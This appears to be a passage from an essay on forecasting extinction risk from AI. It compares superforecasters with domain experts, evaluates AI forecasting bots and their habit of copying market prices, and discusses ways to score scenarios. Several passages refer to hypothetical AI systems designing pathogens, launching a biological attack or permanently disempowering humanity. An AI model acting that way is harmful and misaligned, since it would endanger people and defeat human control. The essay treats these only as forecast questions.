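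The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. They would be useless for forecasting extinction, because a forecaster who assumes that nothing will change will predict survival every year and be right every time until humanity goes extinct.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

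| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were closer on all four AI questions but further off on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In these examples the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their accuracy on AI may therefore not be a good reason to prefer their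 higher estimate of extinction risk.

Faster progress in AI doesn't clearly favour one extinction pathway over another. It could produce an AI system able to design a pathogen before humans are slowly squeezed out, or it could speed up the squeeze by making human workers uncompetitive sooner.

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the short-range questions with his or her estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship, but so far the record gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk or the experts' 3%.

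Asking more short-range questions may not help much. In the institute's later project with sceptics and worried participants, the two groups began about 25 percentage points apart on the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the participants expected the best question that could be answered by 2030 to close only about one point of that gap.

The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Until then, the tournament has tested forecasts no more than about three years ahead.

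### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could forecast pathways cheaply and in large numbers, and their results have been improving. How they compare with the best human forecasters is disputed. *AI forecasting in 2026 (2026)*, which summarises 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four of the site's quarterly comparisons, though one of those results was not statistically significant. The last comparison was in the second quarter of 2025 and used models that are now well out of date. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one of the site's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but only 54 entrants had answered most of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them.

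In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined a different weakness. Half of the questions in each round come from forecasting sites such as Manifold and Polymarket, and entrants can see the site's current price or forecast before they answer.

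Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and an AI system called Cassi came closest. The comparison slightly disadvantages the entries, because ForecastBench scores them against a price ten days newer than the one it shows them. But 75% of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying the older price would have. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71.

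Following the price is a sensible strategy on a busy market, because the price reflects what many people know. But in a pathway market with a handful of traders, one person might buy "engineered pandemic" up to 30%, and twenty bots might then treat 30% as the opinion of a crowd and trade close to it. The market would look deeper and more settled, but the price would still be one person's view. Bots that ignored the price could add information, though many of them would have learned from the same essays about AI risk and might repeat the same mistakes.

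Bots would be more useful for arithmetic, which requires no knowledge of how extinction would happen. They could keep the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers adding up to 100%, or flag the conflict between Manifold's conditional prices that left 13% as the only possible overall risk.

A bot's owner can also instruct it to trade towards its own estimate whatever the payoff, so it can take part even though nobody would be alive to collect after an extinction. But the methods that make bots accurate depend on past results, and extinction pathways have none. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, successful builders adjust their bots' probabilities to fit earlier outcomes and look up similar questions that have already resolved. About 38% of the winners in an autumn 2025 tournament also set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts, to limit the damage from a confident mistake.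 That is prudent in a tournament, but a bot with a minimum of 2% could never report a risk of 0.38%.

All these tests cover short periods. By August 2026, only 57 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters had answered for ForecastBench in July 2024 had been resolved. For market questions, the parity claim is therefore based on events that took at most about two years to settle.

### Checking a scenario

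A scenario such as *AI 2027* can't have a Brier score, because it tells one story without giving each event a probability. Readers can still check its dated claims, such as the cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. One way to grade it is to compare its pace with that of real events. If developments take twice as long as they do in the story, readers can stretch its remaining dates to match, which would move the biological attack from mid-2030, five years after publication, to about 2035.

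If the scenario's early predictions came true on time, that would show that Kokotajlo and his co-authors were right about the speed of AI progress. It wouldn't show that an AI would attack, because many people who expect equally fast progress reject that part of the story. Predictions on which the two sides disagree are a more useful test. Buterin argues that defences against disease would improve along with AI, so the spread of better air filters and early warnings of infection would be evidence for his view. If AI systems were curing cancer while buildings had the same ventilation as today, that would favour the scenario.

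Readers can check part of the slow pathway in the same way, by watching labour's share of national income. But no event before extinction would confirm the disputed step, that poverty would lead to extinction.

Carlsmith's argument is easier to score because he gave each step a probability. If people can build the AI systems he describes by 2070, his 65% for that step will have a Brier score of 0.12. The later steps are conditional, so each can be tested only if the ones before it come true. For example, his 40% for the fifth step, in which AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone, can be tested only if such systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage.
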